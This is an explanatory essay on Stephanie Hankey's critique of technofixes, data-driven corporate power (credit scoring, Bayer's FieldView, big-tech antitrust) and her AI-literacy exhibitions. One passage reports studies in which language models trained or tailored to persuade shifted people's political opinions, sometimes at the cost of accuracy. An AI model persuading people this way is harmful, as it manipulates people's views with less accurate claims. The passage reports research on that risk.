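# Stephanie Hankey on artificial intelligence, corporate power and public understanding of technology

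## Who Stephanie Hankey is and her case against technical fixes

Stephanie Hankey is a designer and technologist who works on the social, political and environmental effects of digital technology. In 2003 she and Marek Tuszynski, an artist and curator, founded Tactical Tech, a Berlin non-profit that teaches activists, journalists and the public about technology and its effects on society. She had studied design at the Royal College of Art in London, edited a magazine called *Pulp* and helped the Open Society Institute set up a technology programme for civil society, according to *Stephanie Hankey*, a speaker profile from the 2015 re:publica digital-culture festival in Berlin.

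Tactical Tech began by training activists in digital skills and security, but its emphasis had shifted by 2015. In *From Information Activism to the Politics of Data*, Ganesh and Hankey (2015) described how new technologies and growing government and corporate surveillance had changed the conditions of rights work. Tactical Tech later created exhibitions for the general public.

Tactical Tech's *Our team* page lists Hankey and Tuszynski as co-founders and executive directors. Hankey leads the work on technology and climate. Berlin Science Week's *Stephanie Hankey* (2024) introduced her as a professor at the University of Applied Sciences in Potsdam, but Tactical Tech's *Stephanie Hankey* (2019), a profile updated since then, puts the post in the past tense, so she has probably left it. The Harvard Graduate School of Design's *Meet the Loeb Fellowship Class of 2022* (2022) lists her as a fellow.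 She has also advised Google on design ethics, so she knows the industry partly from the inside.

Her audiences are mostly hackers, festival-goers and civil-society groups. She spoke at the Chaos Computer Club's congress in 2012 and at two sessions of the Elevate festival in Graz on 23 October 2015. Her 2024 talk at re:publica, *The untold story of the worlds biggest private data set*, was about a collection of farm data. In March 2026 she taught a session of an online course for journalists and campaigners, *Climate Influence and the Information Ecosystem*.

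### The argument of *Efficiency and Madness*

Hankey's fullest statement of her case is *Efficiency and Madness* (Hankey and Tuszynski, 2017), an essay that the Heinrich Böll Foundation, the think tank of the German Greens, commissioned and published. Its title comes from the French theorist Félix Guattari, who held that new technologies foster efficiency and madness at once. Hankey and Tuszynski share the views below, so it would be a mistake to credit any one sentence to Hankey alone.

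Their subject is the technofix, a technology used to solve a social, environmental, economic or political problem. Many critics use the word as an insult, for a patch that lets people avoid thinking long-term, but Hankey and Tuszynski use it as neutral shorthand. Many technofixes are based on techno-solutionism, the belief that people could solve any problem with enough data and the right technology. That term is most closely associated with Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology whose book *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013) Hankey and Tuszynski draw on throughout.

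Cheap phones, sensors and fast networks explain how data-driven systems could spread so quickly. Hankey and Tuszynski trace the reason they spread to a belief in technical fixes, which they take to be more than a century old. One of their examples is Chile in the early 1970s, where President Salvador Allende hired the English cyberneticist Stafford Beer to build Cybersyn, a control room in which officials were to watch the economy on screens and correct it as they went. Their argument also covers artificial intelligence, since they treat the term in a footnote as interchangeable with machine learning. But they were writing in 2017, before today's chatbots, and the AI they have in mind mostly scores, recognises and predicts.

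A purely technical assessment of a technofix will miss something if the belief matters more than the machinery. They borrow from Majid Tehranian, a scholar of communication, who contrasted a "techno-structuralist" view with a "techno-neutral" one in *Technologies of Power* (1990). The techno-neutral view is that a technology is a tool and everything depends on the user. Tehranian argued instead that one has to look at the power structures in which people conceive, design, fund and use it, and ask who decides, who manages and who benefits. He was not a determinist, because he thought the same technology could serve an elite or serve democracy, depending on a continuing struggle.

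To support this view, Hankey and Tuszynski quote the political theorist Langdon Winner as holding that the social or economic system around a technology matters, and the technology itself does not. The sentence is in Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), but he presents it there as a maxim that other people repeat. He grants it some wisdom, then argues that it is not enough, because the design of a thing can itself settle who holds power over whom. The mistake affects the whole argument. On the maxim alone, reforming the owner would cure any technofix, but on Winner's view some designs would stay objectionable under any owner. Several of Hankey and Tuszynski's own cases, including the contraceptive implant, make better sense on Winner's view than on the maxim.

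Three bodies of criticism fill in the picture:

- Feminist critics of science, Donna Haraway above all, deny that anyone can see a society whole, from what Haraway called a "God's Eye View". Hankey and Tuszynski note that staff at Uber really did have a tool named "God View" for watching the company's users.
- From science studies they take Bruno Latour's argument that matters of fact and matters of social concern do not come apart, so that a dispute over, say, the rules for internet traffic is political even when everyone treats it as a job for engineers.
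- Postcolonial critics such as Gilbert Rist and Arturo Escobar point to projects that their sponsors present as development for local people while the profit goes elsewhere.

The best illustration of the postcolonial point also shows how Tehranian's questions apply. In 2015 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, began scanning Syrian refugees' irises to identify them before giving them money and food. Refugees could not lose an iris as they could a card, and the scans helped the agency share out aid equally. But an engineer's report on the scanner's accuracy would not cover who decided to use it or what that meant for the refugees. The agency and its contractor decided, and the contractor's board included a former head of British intelligence and a former homeland security adviser to George W. Bush. Hankey and Tuszynski say the refugees were in no position to refuse. Nobody could tell them what would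 happen to the scans in the long run.

### How a technofix goes wrong

Hankey and Tuszynski follow Morozov in sorting technofixes by how they typically go wrong. Their categories overlap, and they give some cases only half a sentence, so readers often have to fill in the reasoning.

Robotic care for the elderly is their example of a fix that avoids the root problem. They argue that old people lack care because families and social services lack money, and some countries have decided not to spend it. A robot does not change that decision. This argument is persuasive only if robots make the spending less likely, since a government could buy lifting machines and hire more carers as well. The essay has no evidence on whether governments use such machines to supplement carers or to replace them. They make a related complaint about technologies that repair the damage of earlier ones. Their examples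 are L'Oréal's 2017 hairbrush, with sensors that measure the harm styling products and devices do to hair, and a plan by retired Silicon Valley engineers to brighten clouds to counter global warming.

Other fixes are out of proportion to the task. The company Cubic proposed replacing train tickets in Britain with face recognition. A ticket barrier only has to check whether somebody has paid for the journey, and a card is enough for that. To check by face, the operator must hold a biometric record of every passenger, and passengers can't replace their faces if those records leak. This is the easiest of the essay's objections to apply, since it only requires comparing a fix with the simplest thing that would do the job.

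A technical fix can also create a new problem while solving the old one. By Hankey and Tuszynski's account, the Gates Foundation put more than 11 million dollars in 2014 into a remote-controlled contraceptive microchip, about the size of a Scrabble tile, that could stay under a woman's skin for up to 16 years. The developers intended it for poor countries. Whoever controls the chip can turn a woman's fertility off or on, and in a household or state where men make such decisions, that person may not be the woman herself. Hankey and Tuszynski found almost no public discussion of this, which they attribute partly to the fact that many of the women's health organisations that might have objected also took grants from the foundation. They do not consider that a woman with the remote control could stop the contraception herself, whereas a clinician has to remove an ordinary implant.

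They use the term "issue-blindness" for the general pattern in which specialists in one problem fail to see how their solution affects another, and they include their own sector in this criticism. They also raise a less charitable possibility, that environmentalists who promote smart homes may know that the sensors give companies and police access to people's private lives, and may already have decided that this matters less than saving energy.

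Hankey and Tuszynski mention predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it, as something that vendors sell to governments short of money. They also cite the arrest of Palestinians in Israel based on such forecasts as an example of how technology can reinforce existing inequities. The usual mechanism is that police record more crime where they patrol more, the software learns from those records, and its forecasts send the patrols back to the same streets.

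### The credit score, step by step

Lenddo is the case most worth examining. The company's software scored people without bank accounts in Africa and Asia so that they could borrow small sums. This is a clear example of automated decision-making, the use of software to score, sort or judge people.

A lender wants to know how likely an applicant is to repay. A bank would look at her past loans, but she has none. So the lender asks for other data about her, and Hankey and Tuszynski list her Facebook profile, her browsing history and her phone's location data. Software compares these with data from earlier borrowers, whose repayment records the lender already has, and calculates a score. She gets the loan if her score is above some threshold.

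The problem arises when the lender uses data about her friends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two women apply, each with a true 10% chance of defaulting. The lender doesn't know this, but it can see that the first has few friends with bad debts and the second has many. Among earlier borrowers, people like the first defaulted 8% of the time and people like the second 25%. The lender accepts anyone below 15%, so it lends to the first woman and refuses the second, although they are equally good risks. The 25% figure is the correct average for people with friends like the second woman's, but the lender has used a fact about her friends in place of a fact about her.

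Nothing in the system corrects the error. The lender never learns that she would have repaid, because it never lent to her. When she applies again, she still has no record of her own, so the lender judges her by her friends again. And if the lack of a loan makes her fall behind on other bills, she becomes the friend with bad debts who lowers somebody else's score. A scheme meant to reduce poverty could reinforce it in this way, although Hankey and Tuszynski themselves classify the case as an unintended consequence.

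They also describe an effect on speech. A borrower who thinks that political posts might lower her rating may stop posting, even if the software never reads them.

Hankey and Tuszynski describe how the score could harm borrowers, but they give no refusal rates or repayment figures to measure that harm. One could also object that the woman had no credit before Lenddo came along, so a refusal leaves her where she was, while the other applicant is better off. That objection is fair while the score is one lender's experiment. It weakens once many lenders use the same score, or landlords and employers start to ask for it, because she can then be turned away by people who used to consider her. The lender could also leave friends out of the calculation. Tehranian's first question is meant to show that this choice is the lender's and that the borrower can neither see nor contest it.

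### What became of two of them

Hankey and Tuszynski wrote about young technologies, some of which have since had time to succeed or fail. The contraceptive chip has been slow to develop. Early press reports mentioned a product on the market by 2018. Daré Bioscience, an American company, bought the chip's developer in 2019, and in 2021 it announced a further Gates Foundation grant of up to about $49 million for work that comes before any trial in women.

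Predictive policing did spread, and then its best-known American vendor failed. The Los Angeles police gave up PredPol's software in 2020, and the company, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), an investigation for the news site The Markup, Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu compared 23,631 of the company's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes that police recorded there. Fewer than 100 matched, so it is hard to see what the town gained by paying for the software. Plainfield is only one town, though, and crime in any small area on any one shift is rare, so a low hit rate does not by itself prove that the patrols would have done better without the software.

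Neither outcome fits the essay's list of failures very well. Hankey and Tuszynski quote Morozov, who objects to such solutions because they distort the problem in the course of solving it, not because they are unlikely to work. In their own examples, Hankey and Tuszynski mostly accept that the device will do its job and ask what else it will do. They leave out the more mundane failure in which the device does not work or never arrives. That possibility is the first thing a buyer needs to find out about, and asking about it requires no theory of power.

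### Whether the essay gives a usable rule

Despite these criticisms, Hankey and Tuszynski do not oppose technology. They say that we both want and do not want technofixes, and that critics have to accept technologies as both solution and problem. This is a sensible corrective to enthusiasts and pessimists, but as a claim about the world it is nearly impossible to refute, because any success counts as the solution and any failure as the problem.

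They do praise particular projects, above all the Syrian Archive, an independent non-profit effort that had preserved more than 600,000 videos Syrians had posted to YouTube during the war. The archive's staff wanted evidence for later investigations and for truth and reconciliation. They retrained freely available face-recognition software to pick out weapons and ammunition, to learn which arms were in use and who was selling them. Hankey and Tuszynski admire the project because it has no commercial motive, builds on systems people already use, and repurposes a tool for identifying people.

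The model case does well on Tehranian's questions of who decides and who benefits. It does less well on who manages, because the witnesses had posted their videos to a platform that Google owns, under Google's rules. Even this case therefore passes only on balance, as a matter of judgement. Hankey and Tuszynski concede in general terms that grassroots projects also face the ethical questions, and that activists can be solutionists too.

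The essay gives readers no direct way to sort good technofixes from bad ones. Hankey and Tuszynski say at the outset that ending with solutions would be ideal but unrealistic, and they offer questions instead, the last of which is "When, how and why do we just say 'no'?" They do recommend lawsuits to set precedents, better training for designers and more data-sharing by companies. These are ways to put pressure on an industry, but they do not show which technologies to oppose. A panel built on the essay, Bits & Bäume's *Efficiency & Madness in the Technosphere* (2018), at which Tuszynski spoke and Hankey did not, came closer. According to its description, society should deploy technologies only if they contribute to human wellbeing, justice and a healthy planet, and we may not want those that could change whole ecosystems irreversibly at all. This has the form of a rule, but it leaves open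 who judges the contribution and what happens when a technology serves wellbeing but harms justice, as it does in most of the essay's own cases.

We can infer the missing rules from the missteps. A good technofix would address the cause of the problem, be proportionate to it, avoid creating a worse one, and not shift burdens onto people who are already badly off. Breast screening in Sweden is a useful test case for these rules because an AI system has done well there in a large randomised trial.

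Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial of about 106,000 women, software gave each image in one group a risk score, and one radiologist read the low-risk images while two read the high-risk ones. Hernström, Josefsson, Sartor and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, against 5.0 with the usual method. False alarms hardly rose, and the number of readings fell by 44%. A follow-up in *The Lancet* in 2026 reported the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are the ones screening tends to miss. The rate was 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. This showed that the software was no worse on this measure, but the difference was too small to prove it better.

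This technofix should fail the first of the reconstructed rules. Part of the case for the software is a shortage of radiologists, who are trained staff in a public service, and software does nothing to train more of them. In that respect it is like the robot in the old people's home. Yet the evidence suggests that the women in the trial were better served. So "it avoids the root problem" is not a sufficient objection. Someone has to show that the fix makes the root problem worse or harder to deal with.

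A comparison settled the matter in Sweden. It tested the new method against the one the women would otherwise have had, and measured the results by the women's own health. Hankey and Tuszynski never ask for such a comparison, and it would be the most useful single addition to their questions. It would have exposed weak policing software early. For the credit score, it would have meant lending to some of the people the software rejects and seeing how many repay.

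The comparison has its own limits, and it does not address the techno-structuralist questions. The researchers followed women at a handful of sites in one Swedish region, in a public health service where radiologists kept the final decision. A health service cannot learn from cancer counts who should hold the images used to train the software, or what it will pay once it has fewer radiologists and depends on one supplier.

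## How collecting data becomes corporate power

Hankey and Tuszynski think most users of data-driven technology are already in the position of a hospital that has come to depend on one supplier. In their account, people supply details of what they do, through phones, loyalty cards and sensors, in exchange for a cheap or free service. One person's records are worth almost nothing by themselves, but the company pools them with millions of others and finds patterns that no contributor could have found alone. It uses these patterns to improve the service or build other products, or it sells what it has learned. The better service attracts more users, who supply more data, creating a data feedback loop. Competitors without the data fall further behind, and if users leave, most of the value stays with the company.

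Hankey and Tuszynski compare the trade to what the historian Lewis Mumford called a "magnificent bribe" in 1964. Mumford distinguished authoritarian technologies, which are powerful and centrally run, from democratic ones, which are weaker but which people can run themselves. He expected a mixture of the two, in which everyone could have comforts that only a few had enjoyed before, provided they took what the system supplied and asked for nothing else. In the 2017 version, people give up their data in return for the comforts. The comparison suits a free search engine, but it is weaker where customers also pay money and fails where they can take the comfort and then leave.

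### What a tractor records

Hankey uses farm data as an example. In 2013 the American seed company Monsanto paid about a billion dollars for the Climate Corporation, a start-up that analysed weather and fields. The German chemical company Bayer bought Monsanto, including the start-up, in 2018, and the start-up's product, FieldView, is now Bayer's digital farming platform. In her 2024 re:publica talk, Hankey asked who collects, owns and learns from data on more than 60 million hectares of land, and contrasted private gain with the public interest in the climate and the food supply.

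Climate LLC, the Bayer subsidiary that runs FieldView, collects data from working farm machinery through a small device in the cab. *Déclaration relative au Data Act du détenteur de données*, its notice to European customers, lists what is recorded: seeding density and depth, the amount sprayed, and the yield and moisture of the harvest, all with position and time. The device takes between one and ten readings a second, typically on 30 to 45 days a year. The summary of Hankey's talk also mentions data on farm workers. The notice doesn't list this as a category, but timed records of a tractor's location and speed also track its driver's working day.

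Farmers pay $399 for the device, as of May 2024, and an annual fee for the fuller service, according to *Climate Fieldview*, an entry in the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's observatory of farm technology.

Farmers own the data they upload, according to Climate LLC's *Privacy Statement FAQ*. Climate LLC, the rest of the Bayer group and their contractors can see it, and so can anyone the farmer chooses, such as an agronomist. The company promises not to sell farmers' information or use it to speculate in commodities, though it may use it to hedge its own seed and crop production. Climate LLC's *Privacy Statement* also rules out using personal data to set seed prices, except to offer discounts. This exception still lets the company use personal data to charge some farmers more than others.

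These promises cover the farmer's own records. Once Climate LLC has combined and anonymised the records of many people, it treats the result as its own. Its examples include the performance of a maize hybrid by soil type and the average yield of a farming method across a state. It uses such results to develop seed and pesticides, and in Europe it reserves the right to sell them. Farmers who upload their data cannot opt out of this use. In Ag Data Transparent's *CLIMATE LLC*, a set of answers for an American certification scheme, the company tells those who object not to upload, which means they lose some of the features. Anonymised data may remain after farmers close their accounts.

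### Why consent changes so little

FieldView illustrates why Hankey and Tuszynski argue that privacy and consent no longer describe the problem. Farmers consent individually, but the value of their data lies in comparing fields. Bayer can respect every farmer's ownership, keep every field's records confidential, and still learn things about farming across whole regions that no farmer knows.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how lopsided this is. Suppose the yield of one maize variety varies from field to field with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes per hectare. The standard error of the average yield, which is roughly how far it is likely to be from the truth, is 2/√n for n independent fields. A farmer with 4 fields has an error of 1 tonne per hectare, which is too large to detect the improvement Bayer reports for FieldView. FAO gives that improvement as up to 6 to 9 bushels an acre,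 or about half a tonne per hectare if the crop is maize. A company with 10,000 fields has an error of 0.02 tonnes per hectare and would detect the improvement easily.

If the farmer withdraws those 4 fields, the company's error rises from 0.02 to 0.020004 tonnes. The farmer loses the comparison, but the company wouldn't notice the change, so refusing alone gives a farmer no bargaining power. Thousands of farmers refusing together would have plenty. This is a stronger argument for cooperatives and collective contracts than for better consent forms.

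In places Hankey and Tuszynski go further and call privacy an outdated and barely relevant concept. Their own examples do not support that. In one, details of a woman's IVF treatment can become data about her partner's fertility, and the partner's objection would be an ordinary privacy complaint. Privacy law still protects identifiable people, though it barely covers pooled data.

### How far the feedback loop goes

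Bayer uses the loop as a selling point in its blog post *how harvesting data leads to better harvests on the farm*, saying that every acre that joins improves the predictions for each grower. That is probably true, but each acre adds less than the one before. In the invented example, going from 10,000 fields to 40,000 cuts the error from 0.02 to 0.01 tonnes, which is too small a difference to make a farmer change supplier. A competitor with a quarter of the data could give advice nearly as good. Real fields are also not independent, because they share weather. If the yields of any two fields have a correlation of only 0.01, the error cannot fall below 0.2 tonnes, however many fields the company adds.

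Scale matters more when the question is narrower. A farmer may want to know how a particular variety does on a particular soil when planted early in a dry year. If the 10,000 fields divide evenly into 500 such combinations, each has 20 fields and an error of about 0.45 tonnes. Four times as much data would reduce the error to about 0.22 tonnes, which might well be worth paying for. How much the loop favours the leader therefore depends on how specific the questions are, which Hankey and Tuszynski do not discuss.

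They also argue that users cannot extract any value from their data without the company at the centre. This is now only half true of FieldView. Climate LLC lets farmers export their records to a competing service, and since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has allowed European farmers to get the raw files or have the company send them to someone else. Bayer has also added a wireless link that sends FieldView's planting instructions to Operations Center, tractor maker John Deere's platform. But farmers who leave FieldView lose the comparison with other people's fields, and have to hope that the next company's pool of data is as good.

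Customers can find it harder to switch away from a company's machines than from its software. Hankey and Tuszynski describe American farmers who installed hacked Ukrainian software because John Deere's contract barred them from repairing their own tractors. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Deere over its repair restrictions in January 2025.

### How big the pool is, and what it is for

The title of Hankey's talk calls Bayer's collection the world's biggest private data set on the natural environment. Her figure of 60 million hectares matches one in The Climate Corporation's *FieldView™ Guide*, but the platform has grown. AgroPages reported 72 million hectares for 2021, and Bayer's *From Data to Discovery* gives a figure of more than 220 million acres in over 20 countries. That is about 89 million hectares, or roughly 6% of the world's cropland.

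Deere may well have more. In August 2026 one of its executives told analysts that Operations Center had more than 520 million "engaged" acres, about 210 million hectares, according to AgNavigator's *John Deere's Q3 2026 results* (2026). Only 190 million of those acres were "highly engaged", slightly less than Bayer's total, and the two companies may not count in the same way. So "biggest" is doubtful, and it is also close to the industry's own advertising, since Microsoft, which works with Bayer, calls FieldView the largest digital-farming product.

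A third large pool of data belongs to a competitor because regulators insisted on it. Hankey and Tuszynski wrote that competition law can block a merger but cannot be used against the monopolisation of knowledge. A year later, to get approval to buy Monsanto, Bayer had to sell businesses to its competitor BASF, including its own digital farming platform, xarvio. BASF (2026) says the platform now has more than 30 million hectares on it.

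Farm data matters for food and climate mainly because it helps breeders develop seed. To adapt crops to a changing climate, they need records of how each variety did on each soil in hot, dry and wet years. FieldView users are told that their data helps Bayer develop better seed, and in eComercio Agrario's *Bayer demonstrates digital technologies as a key enabler for regenerative agriculture* a Bayer executive also calls digital tools the "recommendation engine" for the company's carbon efforts. Farmers gain if the seed is better. But university breeders and governments planning for bad harvests have no general right to the same records, and Bayer both advises farmers on what to plant and sells the seed. A farmer with four fields could not tell if that advice were slightly skewed. This does not show that Bayer has skewed anything, but it is a good reason to want independent trials.

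Hankey's investigation also contributed to *Synthetic Landscapes*, an installation she made with the film-maker Michael Uwemedimo and the artist Jordan Weber for the 2023 Venice Architecture Biennale. According to La Biennale di Venezia's *Synthetic Landscapes I* (2023), it had a floor of raw earth under a canopy of satellite images and sensor readings, with a soundtrack of farm sensors, seismic soundings, animals and human voices. The work paired the contaminated land of the Niger Delta with the engineered soils of the American Midwest. Information is Beautiful Awards' *Synthetic Landscapes* describes two matching infographics, one for the Delta and one for Iowa, that trace how each landscape reached its current state.

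The pairing is a physical version of a comparison in the 2017 essay, where Hankey and Tuszynski call data collection the "new extractive industry". The comparison works well for showing who profits. It works less well for showing what is lost, because a farmer who uploads a yield map still has the map, whereas oil extraction takes the oil out of the Delta and leaves pollution behind.

### Selling political persuasion

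Pooled data might also give companies power over what people think. Tactical Tech's Influence Industry Project studies the firms that sell data-based campaigning. Tactical Tech's *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* describes the project's *Influence Industry Long List* as an investigation of 500 companies that use technology and AI for political persuasion. Hankey co-wrote an earlier guide, *Personal Data: Political Persuasion* (2019), which divides the trade into three uses of data: as an asset that campaigns acquire and exchange, as intelligence about voters, and as a means of influencing them.

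The existence of five hundred sellers is good evidence that campaigns have plenty to choose from, but not that the products work, and the sellers have a strong incentive to exaggerate. A market with that many sellers does not look concentrated, although many of these firms reach voters through the same few advertising platforms.

The largest experiment so far suggests that personal data adds little to a language model's ability to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk about political issues with 19 language models. The conversations changed opinions, but tailoring the arguments to the person added less than a percentage point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%. The models were most persuasive when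 they made many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Salvi and colleagues (2025) got a different result in online debates. OpenAI's GPT-4 did better than human debaters when it had a few facts about the person it was debating, such as age and political leaning. Without those facts, it did about as well as the humans. But a campaign can get such facts by asking people, and neither study suggests that a persuader needs a large private store of data.

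### The five companies since 2017

Hankey and Tuszynski wrote that it was extremely difficult to imagine anything short of legal action or forced closure displacing Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. Nine years later all five are still among the world's largest companies, so the prediction has held, though it is less clear whether it held for the reason they gave.

In August 2024 the American judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He accepted a version of the feedback loop, finding that Google gathered as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing did in more than 17 years, and that the gap mattered most for rare searches. Google's payments to be the default search engine also helped the loop. In 2021 alone it paid more than $26 billion, much of it to Apple.

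In September 2025 Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share part of its search index and user data with competitors. He gave the arrival of AI chatbots as one reason for restraint. Google has appealed. Hankey and Tuszynski recommend similar data-sharing, but they hoped companies would do it as philanthropy.

Facebook's owner, Meta, won its own case in November 2025. Judge James Boasberg found that the government had not shown that Meta held a monopoly in social networking, largely because TikTok had become a strong competitor. TikTok had entered the American market with far less knowledge of Americans than Facebook had.

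The DNA-testing company 23andMe fits the theory less well. Hankey and Tuszynski call it "Google-owned", but Google never owned it. Google was an early investor, and its co-founder Sergey Brin was then married to 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki. They also describe 23andMe's alliance with the drug company Pfizer as almost impossible to challenge. In March 2025 23andMe filed for bankruptcy, and a non-profit led by Wojcicki bought it for $305 million. It had the DNA of some 15 million people, but the feedback loop never started because a customer buys one test and has little reason to come back.

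### Computing power, capital and votes

OpenAI and Anthropic are the strongest counterexamples to an explanation based on user data. Neither had hundreds of millions of users to learn from when it built its first successful models. They trained on web pages and books, most of which any company could copy, lawfully or not. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Meta had far more personal data than either company, but still felt far enough behind in 2025 to pay about $14 billion for just under half of Scale AI, which prepares training data.

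The early steps of the mechanism still hold. Millions of people wrote the text, the companies pooled it, and the models learned patterns that no single writer could have found. The writers usually did not even get a service in exchange. But the mechanism fails at the step where exclusive data keeps competitors out.

The five big technology companies now rely more on money and computing power to stay on top. Early in 2026 Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta told investors that they expected to spend roughly $500 billion between them that year, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them. Few newcomers can match that spending, so they rent computing power from the older companies and sell them shares. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, and Amazon and Google have both invested heavily in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. In that sense,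 the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic has given Microsoft, Amazon and Google a second way to stay on top.

User data could become important again. Anthropic changed its terms in 2025 so that it can train on consumers' conversations unless they opt out. The open web mostly lacks records of people working with AI. If these records improve the models enough, the feedback loop could start again, with AI companies in the position Google had in search.

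Corporate control is a separate matter from all of these. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and Fortune reported that month on how it divides the votes. A trust whose members may not directly hold the company's stock elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by a company of theirs. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that majority. A defender could say that this lets Anthropic put safety ahead of its shareholders' profit. Still, the answer to Tehranian's question of who decides is a handful of founders and trustees, and it would be the same if Anthropic held no user data. The people who use its models and the people whose writing trained them have no vote.

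## Teaching the public to question AI

People with no vote in a company can still put pressure on it as customers, parents and citizens. Hankey thinks they need to understand its technology to do that well. For the past decade, much of her work has gone into exhibitions and lessons for people with no technical training. Educators often call the aim of such work critical AI literacy, which means knowing how to ask who builds an AI system, who gains from it and whom it harms, as well as how to use it.

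### What Hankey wants young people to know

Hankey gave her fullest account of this in *Lessons to learn*, Willenbrock's interview with her for Germany's Goethe-Institut. She said young people are very good at using technology but don't necessarily understand how it works, and nobody has given them the tools to find out. She added that they care about how technology affects politics and the environment, but schools leave technology out when they teach those subjects.

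Hankey may overestimate pupils' digital skills. According to HEInnovate's *Educating to Thrive in the Digital World* (2026), a background note on European education, 43% of secondary students did not reach basic digital proficiency. Using a device is still different from understanding it, but a teacher who accepted Hankey's assessment and skipped the practical skills would leave many pupils without them.

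Adults also confuse using AI with understanding it. Tuszynski (2026) described workshop participants who claimed an advanced understanding of generative AI because they had used ChatGPT for over a year and picked up some basic prompting (*Don't show me your AI. It is rude!*). When he raised personal data or labour abuse, they talked about how much they depended on their favourite chatbot. He admits that these are one teacher's impressions.

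Hankey says a young person might need to know that an algorithm is grading their exams, or that machine learning is nudging them during a computer game, and how it does so. She argues that they can decide what they will accept only once they know this. The exam example had a recent precedent in England, where the exam regulator used a statistical model in August 2020 to award grades for cancelled exams. The model lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Pupils protested, and the government dropped the model's grades within days. Many of the pupils could compare the model's grade with their teacher's, while a borrower rejected by Lenddo's software had no similar comparison to cite.

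Hankey finds "AI literacy" a difficult term and prefers "digital literacy", by which she means understanding the technologies you use well enough to make informed decisions, dealing with the problems they cause and, when necessary, holding companies and governments to account. Ranieri, Biagini and Cuomo (2026), in *From Digital Literacy to AI Literacy*, argue that existing digital-literacy frameworks are not enough for autonomous, data-driven systems. The older frameworks are adequate for asking who profits from a service but less helpful with chatbots, because someone who understands online tracking well may still not know that a chatbot can invent a source.

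Hankey wants institutions to share the teaching. Groups like Tactical Tech can make independent, topical materials, but schools and libraries are better at adapting them to local needs. She also thinks young people learn most from one another. She made a similar appeal in November 2020 to EUNIC, the network of European national cultural institutes. In *EUNIC DX/AI Week*, Brodigan (2020) summarised her advice as teaching the fundamentals of technology and starting from what students already care about, such as climate change.

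The European Commission (2026) and the OECD have given schools an official framework that divides AI literacy into engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Shaping AI comes closest to what Hankey has in mind.

### Inside the exhibitions

Tactical Tech's best-known exhibition, the Glass Room, looks like an Apple shop but has nothing for sale. Its staff are called "Ingeniuses", after Apple's "geniuses". Hankey told Willenbrock that the exhibition had to borrow the look of aspirational technology to interest ordinary people in what is wrong with it. Willenbrock counts more than 168,000 visitors across the large shows in Berlin, New York, London and San Francisco and the small versions in libraries and schools. Ginn Library's *Glass Room Exhibit Critically Examines Surveillance Culture* describes a small version at Tufts University, with posters on Alphabet and Facebook.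 Visitors could take home a Data Detox Kit, Tactical Tech's guide to changing their digital habits.

The exhibitions about AI are mostly sets of posters that the host prints. Tactical Tech developed the posters, activity cards and guidebook for *Everywhere, All the Time* with help from 300 young people and 100 educators, for use with 13- to 19-year-olds. The materials cover how chatbots work, the hidden labour behind technology, the tricks that popular games use to hold attention, and the physical infrastructure of the internet. Tactical Tech's *Hello AI! Order our new portable exhibition* offers organisations a similar set, with material on AI's environmental impact and the role of Big Tech. A Romanian non-profit, Asociația Techsoup, hosted this exhibition and planned to tour it in 2026, according to Tactical Tech's *Reclaiming Agency in the Age of AI*.

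"Supercharged by AI" is the best documented of these exhibitions. Tactical Tech made it with DensityDesign, a design laboratory at the Politecnico di Milano, and IFLA, the international federation of library associations. The exhibition began touring European libraries in November 2024, with posters on online harassment, scams and political influence, and two books on stereotypes.

Aversa, Mauri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Supercharged by AI* how they made the *Stereotype Machines* books. They asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people can run on their own computers, for images of a family or workers of a given nationality, without specifying anything else. They generated 40 images for each country and kept the 36 with the fewest distortions.

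A visitor opens a book of images arranged in six-by-six grids, with no countries named. She looks for differences between the grids and perhaps guesses which country each one shows. Then she learns the nationalities and looks again. Transparent pages let her separate the people from the objects around them and from the background. She can now see what the model added by itself, such as how many children an Italian family has or what tools a Portuguese worker uses. These details recur across the 36 images in a grid, so she can tell that they are a pattern and not an accident in one picture.

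The grid doesn't show how far the pattern is from the truth. If 30 of the 36 pictures of a country's workers showed men on building sites, a reader would need employment figures to know how exaggerated that share was. Printing one such figure beside each grid would fix that.

The harassment poster is more elaborate. It has 114 accounts of harassment that people posted on Reddit, with parts of the text printed over one another in cyan, yellow and magenta. A phone app acts as a coloured filter, so visitors can read one layer at a time: where the harassment happened, who did it, or the apparent motive. The design is ingenious, but visitors learn more about harassment than about AI. Aversa and her colleagues acknowledge that AI played only a limited direct role in harassment when they made the poster. Some early visitors also worried that they were missing details because there was so much to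 read.

Visitors could take home a Data Detox guide to AI with practical tips on problems such as scams and harassment. Some told librarians that they had shared it with family and friends.

### What visitors learned

IFLA's *Libraries at the Frontline of Equitable AI Literacy* (2025) counts 63 showings of the exhibition in ten countries and 31,146 visitors, as reported by the library networks. To assess what people learned, DensityDesign surveyed visitors before and after they saw the exhibition. It received 1,508 answers to the first questionnaire and 783 to the second, or about 5% and 2.5% of all visitors.

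Before the exhibition, 28% of respondents said they were unaware that AI can influence voters' choices. IFLA reports a big increase in awareness afterwards but does not give the new percentage. More people agreed that image generators can be biased, and more felt confident about recognising scams. IFLA concludes that the project built understanding.

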